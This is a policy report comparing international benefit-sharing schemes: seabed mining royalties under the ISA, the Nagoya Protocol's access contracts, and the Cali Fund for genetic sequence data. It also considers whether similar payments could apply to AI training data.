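A state pays nothing on the first five years of production at a site. In the sixth year it pays 1 per cent of the value or volume of output, and the rate rises by one point a year until it reaches 7 per cent in the twelfth year and stays there. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral is exempt. The payments go through the ISA, which must share them equitably, with particular regard to the least developed and landlocked states. The ISA's 2022 study stated that this money must be kept in a separate account from royalties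 on the Area, since the beneficiaries may differ.

An oil field that yields 100,000 barrels a day at $70 a barrel produces about $2.6 billion a year. The coastal state would owe about $26 million in the sixth year and $179 million a year from the twelfth, which is twice what the nodule mine in the example would pay at its higher rate. However, oil fields often produce most in their early years, which Article 82 exempts from payment.

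No state is known to have paid. Hardly any production takes place so far out, and none is known to have passed the five-year mark. Canada is the most likely to pay first, if the Norwegian company Equinor goes ahead with its Bay du Nord oil project, about 500 kilometres off Newfoundland. The Convention does not specify whether the government or the oil company should bear the cost. It binds only the government, so a state that does not write the charge into its leases will pay from its own budget.

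### Who would make a company pay

A company needs a member state to sponsor it in its dealings with the ISA, and the sponsor must have laws that hold the company to its contract. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, the part of the Law of the Sea tribunal that hears cases about the Area, advised in 2011 that sponsors must make a real effort to secure compliance but need not guarantee it.

This system relies heavily on small governments. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds ISA contracts through two subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which Nauru, a country of about 12,000 people, sponsors, and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), which Tonga sponsors. In July 2026 delegates debated how to establish who really controls a contractor, and one raised the case of a parent company that overrules its subsidiary's sponsor.

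The ISA can itself fine a contractor or end its contract, and member states must enforce the Chamber's decisions as if their own highest courts had made them. The threat of losing its site would be serious for a company that had already paid for its ships. Checking the royalty may be harder, because delegates have not settled whether ISA inspectors may enter a contractor's offices, which are on land under a state's jurisdiction. Inspectors can weigh ore on a ship, but they would probably need the contractor's records to check how much nickel the ore held.

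Nobody has used these powers to collect a royalty, because nobody is mining. The ISA has issued 31 contracts, all for exploration, and charges fees that help cover its costs. Many contractors have spent much less on exploration than they projected, and blame the lack of mining rules. Forty-six countries now want a moratorium or a pause. At the end of its July session, the Council asked for a new timetable instead of adopting the rules, and will resume in March 2027.

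Some states argue that the ISA cannot legally approve a mine until it has rules for sharing the proceeds. They say the ISA cannot show that a mine would benefit mankind as a whole, as Article 140 requires, if nobody knows who will receive the money. In July 2026 Costa Rica, Brazil, Mexico and several others called for sharing rules before mining begins, although most presented this as a policy position, not a legal requirement.

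The legal argument has some weaknesses. Article 140 does not say whether members must agree on how to share royalties before mining starts, and the ISA could hold the money in an account until they did. Also, under the 1994 Agreement, if a state asks the ISA to finish its mining rules and two years pass without them, the Council must still consider an application to mine. Nauru made such a request in June 2021. It is disputed whether the Council must then approve an application, and it has not approved any.

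The political case for agreeing before mining starts on how to divide royalties among states is stronger. States that want mining need the others' agreement now, and they will have much less reason to compromise once mining begins. The division could be settled after the first contract, unlike the royalty rate, which companies need to know before they will invest.

### A second place to apply

In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that it would apply to the United States for permission to mine the seabed. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) handles such applications under the American seabed mining law of 1980. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining. The company's American subsidiary then applied for many of the same areas that NORI and TOML hold under ISA contracts.

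In July 2025 the ISA opened an inquiry into whether these two were breaking their contracts. Both took the ISA to the Seabed Disputes Chamber in June 2026. NORI alleged a "breach of due process" and asked the tribunal to stop the ISA from cancelling its exploration contract, according to Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*. These were the Chamber's first contentious cases, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

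On 18 July the Chamber issued interim orders that let the inquiry continue but required the ISA to follow due process and explain its questions, so that the companies could answer them properly. The Chamber has not decided who is right. On 20 July the Council extended NORI's contract for five years. Several members said the extension had no bearing on the inquiry.

The company thus has two chances to mine. Greenpeace argued at the July meeting that the ISA contracts help the American plan because they keep rivals out of the same area. The company's chief executive, Gerard Barron, welcomed the Chamber's orders as proof that the ISA is accountable to a court.

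The Chamber has no authority over NOAA. On 30 September the Center for Biological Diversity and another conservation group sued the agency for certifying the company's exploration application without publishing the supporting material, according to the Center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In early November the company expected NOAA to decide on both the exploration licence and the permit to mine by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

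The idea of a royalty depends heavily on that decision. The United States told the ISA in July that the seabed rules are a contract among those who joined, and repeated its long-standing position on the freedom of the high seas. Congress let the levy that came with the 1980 law expire after ten years, so a company mining under a US permit would owe the rest of the world nothing under American law. Applications made outside the ISA also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the ISA has reserved for the Enterprise and developing countries, an area nearly the size of Austria.

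Some duties may still apply to the company. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law obliges even non-members to prevent pollution from seabed mining and to assess its effects beforehand. Mathlouthi thinks these duties can be separated from the Convention's bargain over who gets the minerals. They help protect the ocean, but they don't give Malawi a claim to any money.

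### Whether AI has anything like a nodule

A royalty needs an output that outsiders can measure and someone who can refuse access until the user pays. Nodules easily meet the first condition, since outsiders can weigh them and test their metal content, and the miner does not set their market price.

AI companies count their models' output in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. But tokens have no standard price across models, and the same number of tokens might produce a joke or a useful idea for a drug. A fixed charge per token would ignore these differences.

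Revenue is a better measure, but it misses a company's in-house use of its own model. The draft seabed rules deal with the same problem by charging for ore that a miner removes without selling. They can do so because the nickel in an unsold nodule has a known price, but nobody publishes a price for the answers a company's model gives its own engineers.

The second condition is harder to meet. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US government awarded its first leases for seabed exploration in its own federal waters, after a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres. That is about 19 cents an acre, but the government will collect it before anyone has mined a nodule. It can charge because it controls those waters and a company has nowhere else to apply for access to them. The ISA, which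 its members say holds the Area for humankind, has still not received a royalty.

AI has no equivalent of either landlord, since the companies own their models. A payment would be a tax, and the governments of the countries that host the developers and their data centres could collect it by making payment a condition of a licence to train or sell models. But The Metals Company already had rights from the ISA to explore for these nodules, and it still went to NOAA when that looked like a quicker way to mine them. An AI company has many more countries to choose from when it builds its next data centre.

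## Access in exchange for a share of benefits: the Nagoya Protocol

In 1992, governments gave themselves the right to control access to the genetic resources in their countries and to charge for it. Until then, collectors could usually take seeds, soil or plants out of a country without paying anyone. In 1983, members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had called plant genetic resources a heritage of mankind that should be available without restriction. Open access suited countries with seed companies and drug laboratories better than countries whose forests supplied the samples. A company could patent a product it made from a plant it got for free, then sell that product in the country the plant came from.

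The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) replaced open access to genetic resources with national control. Article 15 lets each government decide who may use those in its territory. A user needs the provider's prior informed consent, meaning the provider agrees beforehand, knowing who wants the sample and why. The two sides must also settle mutually agreed terms, a contract setting out what the user may do and what the provider gets in return.

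People expected a lot from such contracts. In 1991 the drug company Merck paid INBio, a Costa Rican research institute, about $1 million for samples of plants, insects and microbes, and promised royalties on any drug developed from them. But few wild samples become drugs. According to the CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), a review of how the Protocol has worked, Costa Rica reports that its pharmaceutical deals of the 1990s brought no significant benefits. The country has since turned to cosmetics, herbal medicines and supplements, which reach the market sooner.

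### How governments reached the 2010 text

The Convention did little about samples that had already left their country of origin. If a company in Europe used a Brazilian plant without a permit, Brazil had no authority over it, and its own government had no specific duty to check. In 2002 Brazil, India, South Africa and other countries with many species formed a group, the Like-Minded Megadiverse Countries, to press for a binding agreement. Governments agreed in 2004 to negotiate one.

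The provider countries wanted user countries to police their own companies, preferably by requiring patent applicants to disclose where their material came from. They also wanted the protocol to cover derivatives, such as oils and other chemicals a plant produces, because many products use the chemical and not the gene. African countries wanted a share of the benefits from samples collected long before the negotiations. The European Union, Japan, Canada and the drug, seed and biotechnology industries wanted predictable permits, a narrow scope, no claims on old collections and no new duties in patent law.

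Near the end of the Nagoya conference in October 2010, the draft Protocol still had many disputed passages. The Japanese presidency then offered a compromise based on private talks with the main groups. Delegates adopted it that night in a package with new conservation targets and a plan to raise money. Some provider countries had made clear that they would not accept the targets without the Protocol.

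The compromise left several disputes unresolved. The protocol defines "derivative" but never uses the word in the articles that set out duties. It covers research on the "biochemical composition" of a genetic resource, so providers can argue that this includes an extracted oil, and companies can dispute it. It does not address samples taken before it came into force. Each country must have at least one checkpoint, an office that collects information from users, but can choose which office, and the text does not mention patent offices. Article 10 requires governments to consider whether they need a global fund for material that crosses borders or has no identifiable provider, and they have still not settled this.

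The Protocol also leaves "fair and equitable" undefined and sets no rate. The Ideas Letter's *The Equity Trap*, an essay by an academic who advised developing countries in a later treaty negotiation, argues that vague wording favours richer countries, which have the technology to exploit it. Provider countries have used the vagueness too. According to Van Vooren and Gevrenova, 14 of the 22 countries that reported income from their access rules in 2026 have laws that cover digital sequence information (DSI) as well as physical samples, even though governments never agreed that the Protocol covers DSI. In February 2026 the parties still disagreed about the Protocol's scope and its relation to other benefit-sharing treaties, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

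### From permit to royalty

Suppose a French cosmetics company wants to test a resin from a shrub in northern Cameroon. It applies to the competent national authority, the office that decides on access. In Cameroon, the office's consent lasts a year, and the company must negotiate a contract in that time with whoever provides the resin, perhaps a village. Once the company has consent and a contract, it can ask for a permit.

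Cameroon can then publish the permit on the Access and Benefit-sharing Clearing-House, a public website that the Convention's secretariat runs. Publication makes the permit an internationally recognised certificate, which the company can show to officials anywhere. By March 2026, 105 of the Protocol's 142 parties had a competent authority, but only 34 had published a certificate.

Under one Ethiopian agreement, for example, the user paid $50,000 at the start and owed a licence fee of $2,000 a year and a royalty of 3.5 per cent of net profits. If the resin went into a face cream that made a net profit of $2 million a year, the royalty would be $70,000 a year, equal to the initial payment plus ten years of licence fees. If the cream never reached the shops, the provider would get only the fixed payments.

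A village would struggle to check a profit figure, because the company decides how much of its advertising and research spending to charge to the cream. The Ideas Letter says that providers who expect to lack the information and leverage to enforce a royalty often settle for a smaller sum up front. The national reports are consistent with this, with 22 countries reporting access fees or other up-front payments for genetic resources and 12 reporting milestone payments, royalties or licence fees. Impatience could also explain the pattern, since an official who must show results this year may prefer $50,000 now to royalties later.

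A provider that asks for a high rate can also end up with nothing. Peru set its rate for the use of traditional knowledge at 15 per cent of net sales. On the face cream, that would be $1.5 million, or three-quarters of the profit. Peru reported that users thought the rate too high, which may have made agreements harder to negotiate.

### Rooibos in South Africa

Rooibos, a bush whose leaves make a red tea, comes from the Cederberg mountains of South Africa and is very hard to grow elsewhere. The San and Khoi peoples knew how to use it long before shops sold it. The Ideas Letter reports that a 2015 government review found a strong case for compensating them for its commercial use.

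The tea industry and the two peoples' councils signed an agreement in 2019. Processors pay a levy of 1.5 per cent of the farm-gate price, which is what they pay for the raw leaves. This price is much easier to verify than profit because the processors all buy the crop in one region and have invoices for it. However, it excludes the value added by packing, branding and retailing, much of it abroad.

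In 2022 the communities received about $800,000. Some people presented this as proof that benefit sharing works, but The Ideas Letter objects that such a modest sum should not have taken thirty years, counting from the 1992 Convention. Both views have merit, since the formula should keep producing money, but the payment took a government review and years of bargaining.

The case is also weaker evidence about cross-border payment than its fame suggests. South Africa's own biodiversity law, which predates the Protocol, required the companies to share benefits. The companies that pay are in South Africa, under the same government as the people they pay. They cannot easily move their business to a country that does not require benefit-sharing, because the bush will not grow there.

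### What happens when a user doesn't ask

In the EU, a 2014 regulation requires anyone who does research on genetic resources to find out whether the provider country required a permit and a contract, and to keep the documents for twenty years after they stop using the material. Users must declare that they have done this when they receive research funding and again when a product reaches its final stage of development. If documents are missing, they must get them or stop using the material. The regulation covers only material obtained after the Protocol took effect in October 2014, so a company can keep working with an older collection without meeting these requirements.

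Several users in Germany could not at first show a permit and contract. Germany fined two of them, and the others obtained the documents afterwards. In some cases, German officials asked the provider country whether its rules applied, received no answer and had to drop the matter. The United Kingdom has sent 12 letters of advice to companies or institutions that were not complying.

Elsewhere there is less checking. Only 65 parties have a checkpoint, only 33 of those have received any information from users, and only 15 have passed any of it on through the Clearing-House. Nearly all Western countries have a checkpoint, but about two-thirds of African parties and three-quarters of those in Asia and the Pacific have none. Those countries are mostly thought of as providers, but their companies and universities also use genetic resources from one another's countries.

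A checkpoint mainly confirms that the documents exist. If the French company has a valid contract but underpays the royalty, the village has to go to the court or arbitrator named in the contract. The official findings of the 2026 review include a request for more information about such disputes, including their number.

A Compliance Committee handles breaches of the Protocol cooperatively. In their decision on its report, in the CBD's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2025), the parties urge, encourage and remind governments to do what they have already promised, and name no country. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026), which covers talks in Nairobi, includes a draft request to find out why no submission has ever triggered the compliance procedure. South Africa wanted the text to state that a shortage of cases does not in itself show that countries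 are complying. But the African Group supported a facilitative, non-confrontational procedure, so user countries are not the only ones that have wanted a weak one.

### What the first national reports add up to

In 2026 governments published their first full national reports on the Protocol. The reporting form is mostly multiple-choice, with space for comments and the amount of money received. The secretariat combined the answers with figures from separate reports under the Convention. Van Vooren and Gevrenova, of the law firm Covington & Burling, reviewed the Protocol reports directly a little later, when more had arrived.

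| | CBD Secretariat | Van Vooren and Gevrenova |
|---|---|---|
| Reports counted | 96 | 103 |
| Countries reporting an amount of money | 23 | 22 |
| Total | about $53m | about $54m |
| India | $34.6m | $35.1m |
| Costa Rica | $5.3m | $5.3m |
| South Africa | $4.6m | $4.6m |

The totals are close, but both rely on what governments wrote about themselves, so their agreement is little evidence that the governments were right. The counts of laws differ more. The lawyers found national legislation in 65 of the 103 countries, while the secretariat found that 110 of the 142 parties had a law, regulation or policy. The secretariat also counted 66 that said they had everything they needed to carry out the Protocol.

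The secretariat treats its total as an estimate. Some governments gave different amounts in their two reports, or used different currencies and periods, so the secretariat used the midpoint between the lowest and highest possible amounts. Several large gaps remain. South Korea does not disclose its figures, to protect companies' trade secrets. South Africa left out what companies pay directly to harvesters. In the lawyers' count, countries with access laws that did not report money had either written zero or left the space blank, and a blank could mean that the amount was unknown.

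The total is inflated in other ways. Brazil's $2 million covers about 25 years, more than twice the life of the Protocol. South Africa applies its rules to both foreign and domestic payers, and an Indian court ruled in 2018 that Indian companies must share benefits too, but the totals do not separate the two groups. The amount that crossed a border is therefore probably well below $54 million.

Van Vooren and Gevrenova calculate that even the full amount is only $6.2 million a year, or about $96,000 for each of the 65 countries with laws. The Marshall Islands earned five times the worldwide figure from tuna alone. By the Indian government's count, India's share, nearly two-thirds of the total, has reached more than 210 individuals and 10,414 local biodiversity committees. Ten of the 23 countries in the secretariat's count received less than $100,000 each.

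Providers can also ask for benefits other than money. Fifty-nine countries reported such benefits, about twice as many as reported money, and these were usually research results, joint publications or training. Malawi's included laboratory training in genomics and tuition, research costs and laptops for graduate students. Nobody has put a value on these benefits, and according to the official findings, countries should document their quality and whether they were delivered. Sharing a research paper costs a company little, while funding a doctorate can give a country a scientist it would not otherwise have had.

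Some payments may also come later. Most of the permits that countries reported were for non-commercial research, and commercial products can take a decade to earn anything. But the Convention has let countries sign benefit-sharing contracts since the 1990s, and Costa Rica, which started early, has received about $742,000 a year.

### Who bears the cost of the rules

Van Vooren and Gevrenova argue that companies are not dodging payment. In their experience, large life-sciences companies commonly spend several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year complying with more than a hundred national laws, and a few spend over $10 million. On those numbers, one or a few companies spend more on compliance than all the provider countries combined receive.

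The lawyers making this argument have an interest in it. Covington advises companies that have to pay, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of the Cali Fund, a common fund for payments on DSI that the article presents as a better model. (Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) found that fund nearly empty in October, two years after governments agreed to it.) The lawyers take the cost figures from their own practice, without naming companies or publishing data. Clients who pay for legal advice on the Protocol are also the most likely to follow it, so their bills can't show how many other companies ignore it.

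The general point is still plausible. A company that screens samples from forty countries needs to know forty sets of rules, but it owes royalties only on the few samples that lead to products. Provider countries also pay for offices and staff. Running Brazil's national benefit-sharing fund cost about $315,000 between 2020 and May 2025, roughly 16 per cent of all the money the country had reported.

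At the Nairobi talks in August, the International Chamber of Commerce asked for clearer national rules, while provider countries pointed to other problems. The African Group cited inadequate resources for carrying out the Protocol. Pacific island states, Peru, Uganda and South Africa urged governments to get their checkpoints working. South Africa called the Protocol a rights-based instrument, and on that view a low yield is a reason to enforce it better, not to give up the right to consent. Zimbabwe said that laws alone do not produce fair sharing and that the Protocol should be judged by its effect on benefits and livelihoods. On present figures, the Protocol hardly meets that standard.

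The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (2026) was concerned that progress on traditional knowledge had been only moderate. It asked for more training and for Indigenous peoples to participate fully in writing the step-by-step procedures that companies want. Otherwise, simpler rules could save money by leaving out the people whose consent takes longest to get.

According to the official findings that the Forum attached to its statement, some countries write more cautious access rules and build their own monitoring systems because they fear losing track of a resource once it goes abroad. This is the best reply to the lawyers, because providers would have less reason to demand so much at the start if user countries enforced the Protocol reliably. Weak checkpoints in user countries may be part of the reason providers require so much paperwork.

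### Charging for training data

A country could try the same bargain with AI developers, who need text, speech, images and records to train their models, but its legal position would be weaker. The Convention gave governments control over genetic resources, while no treaty gives them control over their people's languages or culture. Copyright protects a particular book or recording, but not the language it uses. Under Nagoya, a company needs consent first where the provider requires it. In the EU, a company may copy works for data mining if it has lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out.

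Contracts for training data nevertheless exist and can pay well. In 2024 Google agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. That is more each year than the national reports record for genetic resources over the whole period. Reddit has a single owner and can block companies that copy its pages without permission. Its users also write new posts every day, so a buyer who stops paying loses access to the new ones.

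A hospital in Dakar with 200,000 chest X-rays has some of the same advantages. The scans are not on the internet, and privacy law gives the hospital grounds to refuse access. A contract could allow a developer to train one diagnostic tool on the scans, forbid the developer to pass them on, and set a royalty on the tool's sales. The parties could calculate the royalty because the tool would be a separate product with its own price.

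General-purpose models have no such base. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens. A hundred books in Wolof, the most widely spoken language of Senegal, might come to 15 million tokens, about a millionth of the total. If a developer with $50 billion in revenue paid out 3 per cent of it in proportion to tokens, the hundred books would together earn about $1,500. Wolof speakers might argue that the books are worth far more than that to a company that wants customers in Senegal. That is a reasonable basis for a price, but only the company knows how many customers it expects.

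Tracing is difficult too. The 2023 treaty on life in the high seas gives each batch of samples an identifier. Databases, scientific papers and patent holders must cite it, so that officials can follow a sequence from the sea floor to a product. Developers could record the source of each dataset in the same way. In the EU, they already have to publish a summary of their training content, including the websites that supplied the most text. A broadcaster in Dakar might learn from such records that a company had used its archive. But the records would not show how much the archive contributed to any answer, because training blends everything into the same set of numbers.

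Even a careful provider has less bargaining power when buyers can find a substitute elsewhere. Of the countries that reported under Nagoya, 21 do not require consent for access to their own genetic resources, so a company may find a similar microbe in one of them. A developer who wants Swahili data can get it from Tanzania, Kenya, foreign broadcasters or families in London. The US National Institutes of Health has released more than 100,000 chest X-rays for free, so the Dakar hospital would do better to sell scans that this collection lacks, such as those of tuberculosis at the stage when its own patients arrive. The problem does not arise when only one seller has the data, just as only one region has rooibos.

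Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, recorded hundreds of hours of spoken Māori with its community's help and refused to sell the recordings to outside companies. It wrote its own licence, which treats the broadcaster as the recordings' guardian rather than their owner. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech model it released in 2022, on more than a thousand hours of Māori audio from the internet. Te Hiku controlled its own collection but could not control how others used other Māori recordings.

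The Whisper case also shows the problem of data that companies already have. African governments failed to get the Nagoya Protocol to cover old samples, and an AI rule that began in 2027 would miss nearly everything put on the public internet before then. Developers can keep their copies, and nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. Guinea had a similar problem with Ebola. The Ideas Letter describes how a German institute put the genetic sequence of a virus from a Guinean survivor into a public database in 2014, and the American company Regeneron used it to develop a drug. The usual argument is that Regeneron owes Guinea nothing because it used the sequence and not the virus.

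Payment for past use is possible where the law already recognised a right. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a claim that it had downloaded books from pirate libraries. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, so a novelist in Lagos who objected to AI training on their book would have received nothing unless someone had registered it there.

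Communities would also have to decide who may give consent. In Bhutan, a company wanted to make a health supplement from shilajit, a mineral resin used in traditional medicine. Nobody could identify the community that had provided the knowledge, so the government signed as the provider. Swahili has many millions of speakers in several countries, and any one of their governments could undercut the others. A government that signed for a minority language might also sell something the speakers would rather keep.

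Some countries would rather give the data away. In 2023 Iceland's government worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, and volunteers helped train the model. They feared that Icelanders would switch to English if computers could not speak their language well. In effect, they gave their help to get Icelandic included, and a country in that position is unlikely to ask for a royalty.

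## One common fund in place of many contracts

A contract under the Nagoya Protocol works only if the user has to get a sample from someone who can refuse. Once a laboratory has put the sample's genetic sequence online, anyone can use it without asking for the sample, as Regeneron did with the Ebola virus from Guinea. Governments spent eight years looking for a replacement for these contracts, and in 2024 they agreed that companies should pay into a common fund according to their size, regardless of what they had taken. The fund had received $7,085 by October 2026.

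### How sequences escaped the contracts

Suppose a biologist collects a bacterium from a soda lake in Kenya, under a permit and a contract. The biologist sequences its DNA and, as most journals require, deposits the sequence in a public database. The main databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, share their records. A detergent company in Denmark finds in the sequence a gene for an enzyme that survives hot, alkaline water. It orders a synthetic copy of the gene and starts making the enzyme. The biologist's contract does not bind the company, which has never dealt with anyone in Kenya.

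Kenya could forbid the biologist to publish, but its own scientists rely on the same databases. Brazil, India and Malaysia have instead extended their access laws to digital sequence information (DSI) from their territory. *From global biodiversity commitments to local action* (Makowska-Curran, 2026), a London School of Economics (LSE) working paper, notes that enforcement is still limited at the databases, where users can download sequences without an agreement with the provider country.

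Even a company that wanted to pay would struggle to find out whom to pay. Researchers usually compare a new genetic sequence with millions of others, so the value lies in the whole collection. Only about 15 per cent of the sequences in the main databases are tagged with a country. AI makes it harder to trace where the data came from. Evo 2, a model that the non-profit Arc Institute released in 2025, was trained on more than nine trillion DNA letters from all kinds of organisms. A drug company can use such a model to design a protein without opening a database, and the design is as hard to trace to its sources as a chatbot's answer.

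Lawmakers faced a similar problem with home taping, because nobody could tell which songs people were copying. In 1965 West Germany began charging the makers of tape recorders, and the money went to composers and musicians by formula. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity took a similar approach to genetic sequences. They took up the subject in 2016, agreed in 2022 to set up a fund, and settled its terms in November 2024 in Cali, Colombia. Sequences remain free to download, and large companies in the industries that use them are supposed to pay into the Cali Fund. The fund covers only public sequences that no contract or other treaty already governs, so the Nagoya contracts continue for physical samples.

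Kenya thus gives up a claim on the income from one company's detergent and gets a claim on a pool of money, even if nobody used a Kenyan gene. This is close to the common heritage idea that governments rejected for genetic resources in 1992, although they still reaffirm each state's sovereign rights over its own genetic resources.

### What the fund asks for

The Convention on Biological Diversity's guide for companies, *Unlocking innovative potential and sharing value*, lists seven sectors: pharmaceuticals, food supplements, cosmetics, animal and plant breeding, biotechnology, laboratory equipment for sequencing, and information and technical services related to DSI, including those that use AI. The last sector would cover a company that sells protein-design software, but would not obviously cover one that sells a chatbot.

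Only large companies are expected to pay. A company counts as large if, on average over three years, it meets two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Universities, public research bodies and public databases are not expected to pay. The suggested payment is 1 per cent of annual profit or 0.1 per cent of annual revenue, whichever the company chooses.

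A company with $2 billion in revenue and $300 million in profit would owe $3 million on profit or $2 million on revenue, so it would presumably pay $2 million, or two-thirds of one per cent of its profit. The table shows how the payment changes if profit falls and revenue stays the same.

| Profit on $2bn revenue | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300m | $3m | $2m | $2m |
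| $200m | $2m | $2m | $2m |
| $100m | $1m | $2m | $1m |
| Loss | nothing | $2m | nothing |

The two options cost the same when profit is 10 per cent of revenue. Above that, the payment stops rising with profit. A company that makes a loss can choose the profit option and owe nothing, as could many AI developers if governments applied the same rates to them. Makowska-Curran estimates that a levy on revenue alone, or on profit alone, would raise about twice as much as letting companies pick the cheaper option.

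The payment depends on the whole company's accounts, even if only one of its products involved sequence data. This means nobody has to trace which products used the data. But a seed company that relies on sequences every day would owe the same amount as a food company that used them once if their accounts looked alike.

At least half of the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities, to spend on needs they identify. Most of the rest would go to developing countries for conservation and for training in the use of sequence data. In Cali, governments listed three criteria for dividing the countries' share: how rich a country is in biodiversity, where the sequences came from, and how much help the country needs.

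The second criterion would largely reward countries with well-equipped laboratories, which have sequenced and labelled more of their wildlife. It looks like the fairest criterion because it would return money to the source. Makowska-Curran tested it by counting the sequences that carry a country tag. If this were the only criterion, the group made up of Western Europe, Canada, Australia and similar countries would receive 47.8 per cent of the money, and African states 6.4 per cent. Canada alone accounts for 29 per cent of the tagged sequences. With equal weight on all three criteria, and counting only the countries' half, African states would receive $140 million a year more than their own companies paid in. The Asia-Pacific countries, with their large drug and technology industries, would pay in $367 million more than they received.

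### What came in

The first company to pay was TierraViva AI, a British start-up that uses AI to support conservation. It gave $1,000 in November 2025, nine months after the fund's launch. TierraViva is too small to meet the thresholds, so nobody had expected it to pay. Carbon Brief's *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* (2025) quotes TierraViva's chief executive, Paul Oldham, calling the payment an "ice-breaker" for companies that were hesitating. By the end of the year, the fund had earned $7 in interest and paid a $10 fee to the UN office that holds its money, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026). The fund had $997 left and had distributed none of it.

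The UN biodiversity fund had received $6,085 in 2026 by 20 October. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) lists $5,000 from Prozomix, a British company, and $1,085 from E-BIOM, a Belgian one. Two others had pledged another $3,571. At 0.1 per cent of revenue, a $5,000 payment corresponds to sales of $5 million, a tenth of the threshold. No large drug, cosmetics or seed company had paid.

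The Cali Fund could not afford its own staff. According to its *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report*, part-time staff on loan from the Convention's secretariat spent the first year choosing a steering committee from 95 nominations, arranging two meetings and helping to draft rules. Germany, Norway, Britain and the European Union helped pay for the preparations.

The UN had hoped for between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. The Nagoya Protocol's contracts have brought in about $6 million a year, far more than the fund that was supposed to fill their biggest gap.

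### What it could raise

Makowska-Curran's study is the first to estimate, company by company and worldwide, what the Cali rates would raise. Using financial records from the commercial database Orbis, she found 21,690 companies in 100 countries that work in the seven sectors and exceed the thresholds. If all of them chose the cheaper payment option, the fund would receive $3.6 billion a year, including $960 million from drug companies and $919 million from information and AI services.

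The study leaves out companies registered in the United States because the country is not a party to the Convention, although it is the largest single source of business that depends on sequence data. Coverage is also thin in Africa and parts of Asia. These gaps lower the estimate, while some double counting raises it. Ireland's companies would owe $205 million, mostly because multinationals register business there for tax reasons.

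Participation is voluntary, so the study also estimates how many companies would join. It assigns each company a probability of joining based on its sector, whether it is publicly listed, and how much its sector relies on sequences. A listed drug company has a chance of about 58 per cent (0.5 × 1.3 × 0.9), and an unlisted company in information and AI services has a chance of about 10 per cent (0.15 × 0.85 × 0.75). Across 10,000 simulations that vary these numbers, total payments average $929 million a year, with most results between $591 million and $1.3 billion. Drug companies would pay half of the total, and AI and information services only 11 per cent.

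The sector rates come from research on other voluntary schemes because nobody had data on payments for sequences. That research may be a poor guide to this fund, since joining a scheme that asks for a pledge or an annual report is much easier than giving up 0.1 per cent of revenue. One scenario in the study allows for a slow start, with participation beginning in 2026 at a tenth of its eventual level, which would mean about $93 million that year. By late October, the fund had received roughly one fifteen-thousandth of that amount.

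Makowska-Curran warns that the path is only one of many that are plausible, and a fund in its second year could still grow. For now, the $929 million is best treated as a guess about company behaviour, and so far that guess has been badly wrong. The $3.6 billion is more reliable because it depends on company accounts and fixed rates. It is roughly what governments might collect if they made the payment compulsory, before companies found ways to reduce it.

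### The companies' objections

Trade associations explained in submissions to the Convention why their members were holding back. Sherrington and Healy (2026) examined these submissions in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, written for the environmental news site DeSmog. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA) called the rates "commercially unrealistic" and wanted companies to choose their own. It also sought guarantees that payments would remain voluntary and that paying into the fund would replace any payment for sequences under national or international law. The UK BioIndustry Association, which has 600 members, thought hopes for the fund were too high and asked for clear incentives.

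Companies have good reason to worry about paying twice. A company that pays the full rate gets a certificate showing that it has done its share under the Cali arrangement for that year, but the certificate doesn't bind Brazil or India, which could still charge the company under their own laws. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Guide for Parties* explains that governments are only invited to avoid such duplication. For a company, a certificate of uncertain legal effect is poor value at $2 million.

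The IFPMA's two guarantees would go much further than this problem requires. Together with its request on rates, they would let a company pay whatever it liked and owe nothing more anywhere. A provider country would give up its legal claims in return for a payment that could be $10.

Siva Thambisetty, a law professor at the LSE, told Carbon Brief that complaints about legal uncertainty would be more credible if industry bodies encouraged large users of sequences to start paying. This is a fair point about motives, but a company that paid could still face a second bill. Oldham, who did pay, thought some companies were trying to delay but others had reasonable questions about what the money would be spent on. The fund has no projects to show them, and it needs payments before it can finance any.

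Competition may matter more than any of this. Juliette Landry, of the French think tank IDDRI, told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. A company that pays gets the same sequences as one that doesn't. Governments could solve this by requiring all large companies to pay, or by giving tax relief to those that do, but the 2024 decision only invites them to act. According to Pakhi Das, an adviser at the conservation group Plant-for-the-Planet, no country had passed a law to encourage contributions, and none was discussing one.

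### What governments decided in Yerevan

At preparatory talks in Nairobi in August 2026, many developing countries complained about a lack of transparency in how the fund had been put into operation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 12 August 2026* (2026). The parties to the Convention met again in Yerevan, Armenia, that October. Delegates discussed sequence data, among other subjects, into the final days, but they approved all the main texts, according to Carbon Brief.

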